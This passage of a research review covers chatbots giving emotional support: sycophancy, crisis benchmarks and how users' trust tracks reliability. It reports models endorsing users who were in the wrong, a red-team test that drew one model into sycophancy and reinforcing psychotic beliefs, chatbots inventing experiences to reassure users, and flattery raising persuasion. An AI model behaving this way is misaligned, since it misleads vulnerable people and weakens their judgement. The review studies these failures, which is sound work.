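Sycophancy matters most in such cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The community may have misjudged some conflicts,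 and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that the models tested are poor judges of their users' quarrels.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot less reliable, even when its replies are kind, because its answers become less informative. Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are in the wrong, and it sides with 51% of them and with 90% (an invented figure) of those in the right. Of all the people it sides with, 36% would then be in the wrong, down from 50% of everyone who asked. An anxious person who asks whether a friend has reason to be angry would be comforted to read "you did nothing wrong", but the reply would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

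Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, the researchers varied the chatbot's tone separately from the content of its replies. Agreement affected participants' judgements, but a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference.

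Repeated sycophantic advice has milder effects, but they extend to other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed a personal topic with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. People who used the agreeable chatbot felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and found it more helpful. But they didn't feel better understood by other people or become more open to being wrong. They spent no less time with others, but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The most likely explanation is that friends and family seemed less understanding by comparison.

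The four standards conflict most sharply over sycophantic advice. Such advice does best on how people feel right away, and people also choose chatbots on that basis. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% preferred the agreeable one. In a separate comparison, participants rated the agreeable chatbot's practical advice and new perspectives no higher than the neutral chatbot's.

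Users' ratings of a chatbot can also change while the chatbot stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information about them.

### Structured coping exercises

Chatbots ought to be good at guiding coping exercises, because the exercises have standard instructions that a chatbot can adapt to the person's day. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish that works this way. The user reports their mood and talks to a chatbot named Sunnie, which suggests an activity such as journalling, a gratitude exercise or a mindful walk. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions either to use the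 app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

By week six, students with the app reported more positive emotion than the waiting-list group, by a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. Mindfulness declined over the term in the waiting-list group but held steady among those with the app. These are the most encouraging results of any trial discussed here, because they lasted for weeks and extended to students' social lives. The app's design may help explain them, since many of its activities encourage users to connect with other people.

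But depression, anxiety and stress did not measurably change. The students were not a clinical sample, and many may have had little anxiety to begin with, so this doesn't show whether such an app would help anxious users. A waiting list is also a lenient comparison, because people may improve just from doing something they expect to work. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes Flourish. The trial also tested the app as a whole, and the activities may not have been what mattered most. When students described the experience in their own words, 22% credited the chatbot and 8% the activities.

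### Recognising a crisis and directing people to help

Tests of how chatbots handle crisis conversations go out of date quickly. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, describes a 2025 study in which Santos and colleagues tested six leading models. The models met many of the safety criteria set by mental health professionals, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Models tested in 2026 score well on recognising a crisis, and their remaining weaknesses are mostly in what they do next.

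Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. For each conversation they also settled a list of things that a good reply should do, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

Score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

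If a conversation had three criteria with weights of 20, 12 and 8, a reply that met only the first and last would score 28/40, or 70%. The median model scored 71.4% overall and the best scored 88.4%. Scores varied greatly across the seven kinds of criteria, as the table shows.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
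| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm but less good at taking the steps that clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for directing the person to help. The missing step might be a specific crisis service or safety measure that suited the situation, which can matter a great deal to someone in danger. Most of the conversations with a missed step still included some route to human help. Only 5.5% of them included none, which is about 2% of the crises that the models had fully recognised.

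A second benchmark gives a more favourable picture. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and others were at no risk. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items both had rated. The 33 models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement across their various settings. The leading models also scored close to the maximum on supportive conversation and psychological knowledge, which are relevant to comfort and coping exercises too. When the danger was imminent, overall scores fell by less than half a point.

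The models differed most in risk exploration, which means finding out enough about the person's situation to understand the danger. Scores averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A model can therefore express concern well without asking the questions that would show how serious the danger is.

The two benchmarks' results differ mostly because they score different things. Vowels and colleagues include many general qualities on which nearly every model does well, while Rein and colleagues require particular actions in the final reply. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall impressions of whether a reply was adequate, and longer replies tended to affect the rankings. Vowels and colleagues checked their simulated patients against real conversations, but only with people who were not at risk. Real users may also be harder to help. The Oxford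 Internet Institute describes a study, not about emotional support, in which models that did well on standard tests faltered with real people, who often did not know what information to give them.

Stigma is a separate problem, and there is little recent evidence on it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models showed stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. The high scores for avoiding moralising are reassuring but do not rule out stigma, because a model can be polite to someone and still make prejudiced assumptions about their condition.

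Most people who need professional help are not in a crisis when they write to a chatbot. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to them in everyday use, based on 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in a questionnaire on depression symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations that the researchers checked for this, about twice the rate of the others. But ChatGPT directed them to professionals in 16.9% of health and mental health conversations, compared with 16.0% for everyone else, a difference well within what chance would produce.

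Referrals did not rise with need, which is more telling than the overall rate of one in six. Many of these conversations may have concerned minor ailments, and a person with depression doesn't need a referral every time they write. ChatGPT could not see the questionnaire, but a human friend might notice if someone repeatedly asked for support at night over several months. Another language model assigned the labels for referral and support-seeking, and the researchers did not validate them, so the study could have missed small differences. It also measured depression rather than anxiety, and anxious users may get different replies.

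### Long conversations and new versions

Chatbots may give worse support as a conversation goes on. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns, nearly all of which had three messages from the user. The two scores come from different conversations, so the longer ones may have been harder for reasons other than length. Clinicians could not label individual turns consistently enough to show where replies went wrong.

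Chatbots can behave unsafely in much longer conversations. Rein and colleagues also had people try to draw one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, into unsafe behaviour over about 40 exchanges, and recorded at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations. Sycophancy was the most common violation, occurring in 15 conversations. The model encouraged emotional dependence in ten and reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten. Because the testers were looking for failures in a single lightweight model, these results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The top scores in K-Bench came from conversations of up to 20 turns, which suggests that good models can stay reliable for at least that long when nobody is trying to mislead them.

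A chatbot can also become less reliable when a company replaces its model. The professionals in the study by Kumar and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's advice to that of its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. In DistressBench, Muse Spark's score fell from 88.4% for version 1.2 to 84.9% for version 1.3. In K-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored highest on suicide and self-harm, the newer GPT-5.5 on substance misuse, and Claude Fable 5 on domestic violence. A user who has learned what one version does well therefore can't assume the next will do it as well, even if the app looks identical.

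Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. If the rise continued, newer chatbots would tend to feel more comforting, but there is no sign that they do more for people's health.

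New versions also make the outcome trials hard to apply to current chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading ones of its time. Benchmarks can cover a new model soon after its release, but they don't measure how its users are doing a month later. The best evidence on user outcomes therefore comes from different chatbots than the best evidence on current models.

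## Whether users' trust follows a chatbot's successes and failures

Chatbots are better at some kinds of support than others, and a new version can be worse than the last, so people can rely on them sensibly only if they notice these differences. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, in four experiments with advisers that differed in how often they were right. Participants adjusted to an AI adviser's reliability when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback they made no significant adjustment, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had been right four times.

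### Four experiments with reliable and unreliable advisers

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not that answer was right.

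In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment | People deciding | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
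| 1: AI conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

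The percentages can be compared within an experiment but not always between experiments, because the fifth question differed. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure of their answer to it. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so following the adviser meant giving up a correct answer. In the fourth, they had been confident in their answer, but it was as likely to be wrong as right.

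The third experiment gives the best evidence that feedback made students' trust follow an adviser's record. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments used separate groups of students at different times, who might have differed in other ways. With feedback, 67% switched to the answer of an AI adviser that had always been right, and 21% to that of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% switched to the reliable adviser's answer and 48% to the unreliable one's. Only 97 people were in the two groups without feedback, so the experiment could have missed a small adjustment to the adviser's record, although the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

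Even with feedback, 61% of participants in the first experiment followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times, more than the roughly 40% expected by chance. Participants had noticed that it was bad, and afterwards rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, participants in the second experiment still reported that the reliable adviser had made fewer mistakes than the unreliable one, but it was no more persuasive.

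Feedback also had a drawback in the third experiment. Participants who had seen the adviser proved right four times were more likely to be persuaded to abandon a correct answer than those who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). They had learned how reliable the adviser was overall, but this did not help them recognise its first mistake.

### People compared with chatbots as advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online. Some of them advised other participants by text message, and GPT-5 advised the rest. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a program, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

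A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was small and not significant. One likely reason is that human advisers often explained correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for a right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The human advisers were strangers defending answers they had not chosen, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people trust a chatbot more than a friend or a therapist.

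Participants' trust in the AI adviser was high from the start. Among those who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person. A good record may have raised trust in GPT-5 further, but there was clearer evidence that trust fell when feedback exposed mistakes. If users of support chatbots also begin with high trust, they mainly need to learn about failures and will learn little from good experiences.

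### How much a quiz resembles a request for support

In the experiments, as in emotional support, a person who was unsure of something discussed it with a fluent adviser in ordinary language. But participants in the quiz had no money or relationships at stake, and they held all their conversations in a single session. The adviser also argued for wrong answers on purpose, which a support chatbot would not normally do. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months has far more evidence about it and more reason to care whether it is right.

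A user may also know a lot that a chatbot doesn't, such as how their mother usually reacts to criticism, and the experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge can help. When participants were 50% sure of their original answer, AI advisers were about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. When participants were 90% sure, the advisers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth, mostly because people who were confident and correct resisted being misled. But people tend to ask for advice on matters they are unsure about, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

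Resisting a false answer did not make participants warier of the AI. In the early conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Its record made no significant difference by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. A user who thinks "that's not what my sister is like" might similarly dismiss one reply and trust the next just as much.

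Some earlier experiments found that people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback. In one, people trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as people's own answers tend to be right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by having the adviser agree with participants on half of the early questions in every group. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with users even when they are wrong, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of quality will trust it more than it deserves.

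The quiz with feedback is closer to a best case than to ordinary use, because participants saw the right answer immediately and could not dispute it. The quiz without feedback is a better guide to emotional support, although people may react differently to advice about their own lives than to physics questions.

### Why support rarely shows whether the advice was good

The results of personal advice often come late. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to confront a brother about money may not know for months whether it was wise. By then, they may have had dozens of other conversations with the chatbot, and the brother may have changed jobs or talked to someone else. Even if the user remembers the advice, they cannot easily tell how much it affected the outcome.

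Users also never see what would have happened if they had acted differently. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), a study of 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, one participant wrote that they had used a chatbot's method to talk to their partner "and the situation became better". The method may have helped, but any calm conversation might have helped as much. The researchers who tested GPT-4o's personal advice could compare its effects with those of a chat about hobbies, but a user knows only that they followed the advice and felt better.

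Relief comes quickly and does not depend on good advice. Volpato and colleagues collected 92 diary entries over two weeks, along with interviews and 75 chat transcripts. Of the 24 participants, 22 described starting conversations with difficult feelings and feeling better during or after them. Some found relief just in typing out their feelings, which would help whatever the chatbot replied.

Events can seem to confirm a baseless reply. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative would come looking for them. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that the abusers had not found or harassed any of them, though it had no such experience. The reply may still have calmed the participant, and if the relative never appears, it will also look correct. Many feared events never happen, so a chatbot that reassures everyone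 will often be right. The cases that would expose its poor judgement may be too rare for any one user to learn from.

### What happens to trust if people learn from relief

A simple rule shows where this kind of learning leads. After each session, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest signal:

new trust = old trust + a × (signal − old trust)

The signal is 1 if the session seemed to go well and 0 if not, and *a* is the fraction. This is a session-by-session version of the earlier equation for operators' trust.

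Suppose that trust starts at 0.5 and the fraction is 0.2. A session that seems to go well then raises trust to 0.6, and one that doesn't lowers it to 0.4. Suppose also that a chatbot brings relief in 85% of sessions but gives good advice in only 55%. These numbers are invented. If users learn from relief, their average trust after *n* sessions is:

expected trust = 0.85 − 0.35 × 0.8ⁿ

Expected trust is about 0.81 after ten sessions and gradually approaches 0.85. If users could instead see whether the advice was good, expected trust would be about 0.54 after ten sessions and approach 0.55. Users who cannot see this end up trusting the chatbot's advice far too much, even though they respond consistently to every session.

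Learning faster would not help users who go by relief, because their trust would still settle around the rate of relief. Their initial trust also matters little. If trust began at 0.8, closer to the high initial trust in the quiz experiments, ten sessions of learning from relief would bring it to 0.84, while ten sessions of learning from the quality of the advice would bring it down to 0.58. Occasional feedback would help little. If users found out whether the advice was good in one session out of ten and went by relief in the other nine, trust would settle at 0.82.

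The rule also shows how someone can keep separate levels of trust for different functions without gaining any resolution. Suppose a chatbot explains breathing exercises well 90% of the time and judges crises well 20% of the time, but both kinds of conversation bring relief in 85% of sessions. A careful user who tallied relief separately for each would end up with trust of 0.85 in both. To distinguish the chatbot's ability at the two functions, the user would need a signal that differed between them.

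Users can make relief an even less reliable sign of good advice by adjusting the chatbot to suit themselves. In the study by Volpato and colleagues, 17 participants described learning to shape a chatbot's replies, and several said this increased their trust. One felt "unseen" by the replies, changed the chatbot's instructions, and in the next diary entry reported feeling more validated. Such changes are reasonable, and clearer instructions may well lead to better advice. But if users keep the settings that make them feel most understood, they can feel relief more often without getting better advice.

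Real people don't adjust their trust as regularly as this rule describes. They may give more weight to one terrible reply than to ten pleasant ones, or stop noticing routine sessions. Volpato and colleagues think the good feelings probably encouraged users to keep coming back, but diaries and interviews can't establish that each session changed users' trust. The rule shows only that more experience does not correct overtrust if relief is the main signal.

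### Fluency, confidence and empathy

Users who cannot see how advice turned out can still judge the reply itself. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people are influenced by how fluent, confident and quick a reply is. Psychologists have long known that people find smoothly presented information more believable, and even judge statements to be truer when the type is easy to read. Fluency can be a rough sign that a person is knowledgeable, because most of us hesitate or get muddled when we don't know what we are talking about. But chatbots can write equally well whether they are right or wrong, partly because, according to Jaidka and Cai, standard evaluations reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

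In the transcripts that Volpato and colleagues collected, chatbots proposed solutions assertively to 11 participants, sometimes calling their answers the truth or an objective evaluation. Some participants came to see chatbots as objective and unbiased, and the researchers think this language may have contributed.

Flattery also seems to be persuasive. Jones and colleagues analysed the quiz conversations and found that an AI adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about two and a half times the odds of persuading them, after adjusting for whether the participant had begun by disagreeing or asking probing questions. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link, but a compliment does not seem to be evidence that an adviser is right about physics.

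The evidence that empathy misleads people is weaker. Jaidka and Cai argue that emotional support deepens trust in chatbots even when users can't verify what the chatbots write. But in the experiments described earlier, a warmer tone didn't make a chatbot seem more helpful or significantly change people's judgements of a conflict. Empathetic language is also a fair guide to whether a chatbot will be comforting, though it misleads users who take it as a sign that the chatbot's facts or its judgement of a situation are sound.

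People could make up for poor cues by checking what a chatbot tells them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations on all kinds of subjects. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, they asked the chatbot to back it up or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Some of the other users may have checked elsewhere, which the transcripts would not show. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor substitute for independent evidence, because the same system produces both answers.

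Chatbots often sound as if they have evidence when they provide none. Biswas and Lin found phrases that appealed to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of these answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Their method counted some phrases that were not appeals to authority, so the true ratio of appeals to web addresses may be nearer 16 to 1 than 24 to 1. Even when sources are available, people rarely click on them. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked on a source in an AI-generated search summary in 1% of visits.

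Frequent users of chatbots for support may be more careful. In the interviews and diaries, 11 of the 24 participants said they had come to trust a chatbot partly by verifying its claims, for example by asking for references or comparing its answer with a doctor's. These checks are sensible, but they work best for general information, such as whether slow breathing reduces tension. A reference cannot confirm that a particular friend is angry.

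### Whether users trust each function separately

Most surveys cannot show whether users' trust follows a chatbot's successes and failures, because they measure trust with a single overall rating. Amat-Lefort and colleagues measured trust this way for language models that people use for emotional support.

*Collective Voice* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people can trust a chatbot's comfort and its information separately. In the study, 26 women with eating disorders used two chatbots for ten days each. RecoveryTeller presented itself as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder and told stories about that recovery before making suggestions, while WellnessBot acted as an ordinary mentor. Both ran on the same version of GPT-4, and in a test beforehand they had offered emotional and practical support about equally often. Participants knew that RecoveryTeller's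 experiences were simulated. They compared the two chatbots after using both.

| What participants compared | RecoveryTeller higher | WellnessBot higher | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |

RecoveryTeller's stories made people feel closer to it, but most did not trust it more. Choi and colleagues distinguish emotional trust, the sense of being understood and supported, from epistemic trust, the willingness to treat guidance as credible and relevant. Several participants felt emotional trust without epistemic trust. One said she could lean on RecoveryTeller more because it seemed to have been through the same thing, but trusted it less for expert information. Another trusted it less because it kept claiming to have had her exact experiences.

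Other participants did come to trust the chatbot's advice more because they felt close to it. One said that her sense of connection had gradually turned into trust in the information as well. Another told RecoveryTeller that its advice felt more genuine because it came from experience, though the chatbot had no such experience. Some women gave the advice more credit because they believed it drew on the knowledge of many real people who had recovered. In fact, the researchers had no checked collection of recovery stories and had only instructed the model to play the part of someone who had recovered.

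The study was small and didn't measure how accurate each chatbot was, so it can't show whether the more trusting participants were wrong to follow the advice. Having two chatbots with different characters probably also made it easier to think about comfort and information separately, whereas most people get both from the same chatbot.

Research on agreeable chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues provides more evidence that people judge emotional support and practical advice separately. People placed much more importance on getting understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Participants thought that the agreeable chatbot gave more emotional support and validation than the neutral one, but no better practical advice. However, they also rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do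 next, which could affect their decisions even if they judged support and advice separately.

A larger survey, *Seeking With Sentiment* (Zhang and Sreepada, 2026), suggests that people's feelings about AI are connected to their trust in its information. It covered 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Most did not feel strongly attached to it, with an average emotional attachment score of 2.7 out of 7. But those who were more attached also rated its information and recommendations as more reliable, which was how the survey measured trust. A one-standard-deviation increase in attachment was associated with a 0.26-standard-deviation increase in trust, after adjusting for demographics, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and how often people used it for different kinds of information.

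People who were more attached also used AI more for information. The link was strongest for personal advice (0.30), followed by politics (0.21), health (0.13) and science (0.09), which suggests that attachment affects some uses more than others but isn't confined to personal matters. Feeling close to a chatbot is an understandable reason to talk to it about a relationship, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot's information about medicines or elections is accurate.

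Knowing more about AI did not consistently weaken these links. Among people with high AI literacy, who reported being able to use and evaluate AI well, attachment was less closely tied to trust but more closely tied to using AI for health and political information. The link between attachment and trust was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier, the opposite of what Zhang and Sreepada had predicted. These findings come from a single survey, so trust may have led to attachment, or frequent use may have led to both.

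In the interviews, people described both judging a chatbot's functions separately and failing to do so. Nine of the 24 participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues had started with other tasks and moved on to emotional support gradually, sometimes by accident. One had asked ChatGPT about ordinary doubts and at first saw no point in sharing feelings with a robot. Success with homework or emails is weak evidence that a chatbot will be good at comfort or personal advice, so the move to emotional support looks like trust, or at least familiarity, carrying over from one function to another.

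Once they were using chatbots for support, however, most participants described limits. Twenty-one of the 24 said they stayed in control of the conversation, and most explained that they judged the replies for themselves. Nearly half thought people with severe problems also needed human support, and some would not recommend chatbots for severe depression or thoughts of self-harm. But these are self-reports, which may not match how people behaved. One participant who had used a chatbot for support for six months said conversations now started almost automatically, without much thought about the subject. The study was also of frequent users, so it may have missed people who stopped using a chatbot after it badly let them down.

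These findings are compatible if people can tell comfort from information when they think about it, but let their feelings towards a chatbot influence how much they ask it and believe it. The distinction is clearer when researchers ask people to compare functions than when they measure how people use chatbots. It is also very broad, since personal advice, which had the strongest link with attachment in the survey, falls between comfort and information. None of these studies measured both how reliable the chatbots were at each function and how much users trusted them for it. Participants who separated functions may therefore have had good resolution, or they may have been like the invented user Dev, whose trust varied greatly but was highest where the chatbot was weakest.

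### Whether trust changes when the chatbot does

Within a conversation, doubting one answer does not seem to make users much more suspicious of the next. Biswas and Lin found that people who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but mostly because some conversations contained a lot of questioning throughout. When the researchers compared answers within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a small decrease to an increase of about eight points. This resembles the quiz without feedback, in which people resisted particular falsehoods without becoming warier of the adviser.

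Users' trust can also change when the chatbot stays the same, as happened in the five-day study of relationship advice. Participants may have been learning what the chatbot could already do, or becoming more familiar with it.

Users notice changes in a chatbot's personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than the previous model. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

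Many users wrote about the change as the loss of a relationship, describing their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that did, also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more devoted to it than most users.

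The reaction shows that these users were sensitive to change, but not that their trust followed reliability. Replika's update removed a form of intimacy, which has little to do with whether the app gives good advice. The ChatGPT case is harder to interpret. A less sycophantic model should be a better judge of its users' quarrels, so anyone who trusted it less because it had stopped agreeing with them would have lost trust as its judgment improved. But the professionals who compared the two models' advice on self-discipline also preferred the older one, so some of the complaints may have been justified. The posts recorded grief and anger, not trust in particular functions, so they don't show whether users were responding to worse advice or to less agreement. Both updates changed how the chatbot behaved towards its users, which was easy to see. Users would find it much harder to notice an update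 that left the tone alone but made the chatbot worse at judging whether someone was in danger.

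## What anxiety changes in trust and reliance

Anxious people might rely on chatbots more than other people do because they trust chatbots more. Or they might trust chatbots no more than anyone else but turn to them more readily, because talking to a person frightens them or because they badly want an answer. Their trust would be worse calibrated than other users' only in the first case. Several studies connect anxiety with emotional or hard-to-control use of chatbots, but few of them also measured trust, and those that did found conflicting results on whether anxiety raises or lowers it.

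### Social anxiety

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, compared people with different degrees of social anxiety. In March and April 2024, they surveyed 159 adults with an average age of 23, recruited mainly through the researchers' university. Participants filled in the Social Phobia Inventory, a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, and said whether they would be open to using a chatbot to manage social anxiety.

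Of the 41 participants with severe or very severe social anxiety symptoms, 12 were definitely willing and three were not interested. Of the 65 without social anxiety, 11 were definitely willing and 16 were not interested. After adjusting for how long and how often people had used chatbots, those with severe or very severe symptoms had about three times the odds of giving a more willing answer. But people with mild or moderate symptoms were not measurably more willing than people with none. The finding therefore depends on those 41 people, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.048 for severe symptoms and 0.022 for very severe ones).

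Few participants had acted on this willingness. Of the 111 people whom the researchers counted as showing signs of social anxiety, only nine had turned to a chatbot for support with it, and 59 had sought no outside help. The figure was higher on a separate question about the past six months, where 32 of all 159 participants reported using a chatbot for social anxiety at least rarely. As with the English pupils, people may not think of a chat about a worry as seeking support. Either way, the survey provides much more evidence about who would consider a chatbot than about who relies on one.

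Wang and colleagues' survey also leaves open whether severe anxiety raises trust. They measured trust with six statements, such as "I believe GenAI chatbots act in my best interest", and found that people who trusted chatbots more were more willing to use them (a correlation of 0.30). They write that people with severe symptoms tended to trust chatbots more, but they report no test of this. Their other findings don't establish it either, because severity and trust could each correlate weakly with willingness and still be unrelated to each other.

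The claim about trust comes from interviews with 17 participants. Those with severe symptoms mostly talked about comfort and freedom from judgement. One rehearsed what to say even before seeing a therapist but felt no need to with a chatbot. Another had told a chatbot that its name was Alyssa and that they were friends, and said it had cheered them up "almost like an older sister". Participants with milder symptoms talked more about accuracy. They had caught chatbots inventing references, or complained that they forgot earlier conversations. One pointed out that a human therapist can push back, whereas users control a chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between emotional trust and cognitive trust, which concerns technical reliability.

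The difference may be due to prior chatbot use rather than severity. In the study, the people with severe symptoms had already used chatbots for social anxiety, while those with milder symptoms had not. People who have had comforting conversations with a chatbot have more reason to mention comfort, however anxious they are. The study didn't include a group of people with severe symptoms who had no experience of chatbots, so it can't separate the two explanations.

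If severely anxious people judge chatbots mainly by warmth, their main problem would be poor resolution, because their trust would depend on a chatbot's tone rather than the quality of its advice. The participant who named the chatbot Alyssa described how this might happen, saying that people are more inclined to believe someone they feel emotionally connected to, even if it is a chatbot. But not everyone who found chatbots comforting thought highly of them. A participant with long experience of therapy called them "slightly better than a bad psychotherapist". Someone who has only had bad therapists could share that opinion and still rely heavily on a chatbot.

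### Attachment anxiety

Researchers have tested the link between anxiety and trust more directly for attachment anxiety, the fear that partners or friends will leave. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT often and examined the chat histories of 105 of them. Participants rated statements about romantic partners, such as "I worry about being abandoned", and statements about their experience with ChatGPT.

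People with more attachment anxiety felt more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT. They were more likely to say that they felt understood by it, that talking to it brought relief, and that they found it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people (about 39% of the whole sample agreed with this last statement). They also trusted ChatGPT more. After adjusting for age, gender and frequency of use, trust was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in attachment anxiety. People with more attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness, trusted it slightly less.

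This is the clearest evidence that a kind of anxiety goes with higher trust in a chatbot, but trust was measured with a single statement about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information. This measure makes the result more surprising in one way, because a fear of being left by a partner has no obvious bearing on whether ChatGPT is right about mortality rates. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people who feel attached to AI rate its information as more reliable. The researchers did not check how accurate the answers were, so the less anxious participants may have been the ones who misjudged ChatGPT.

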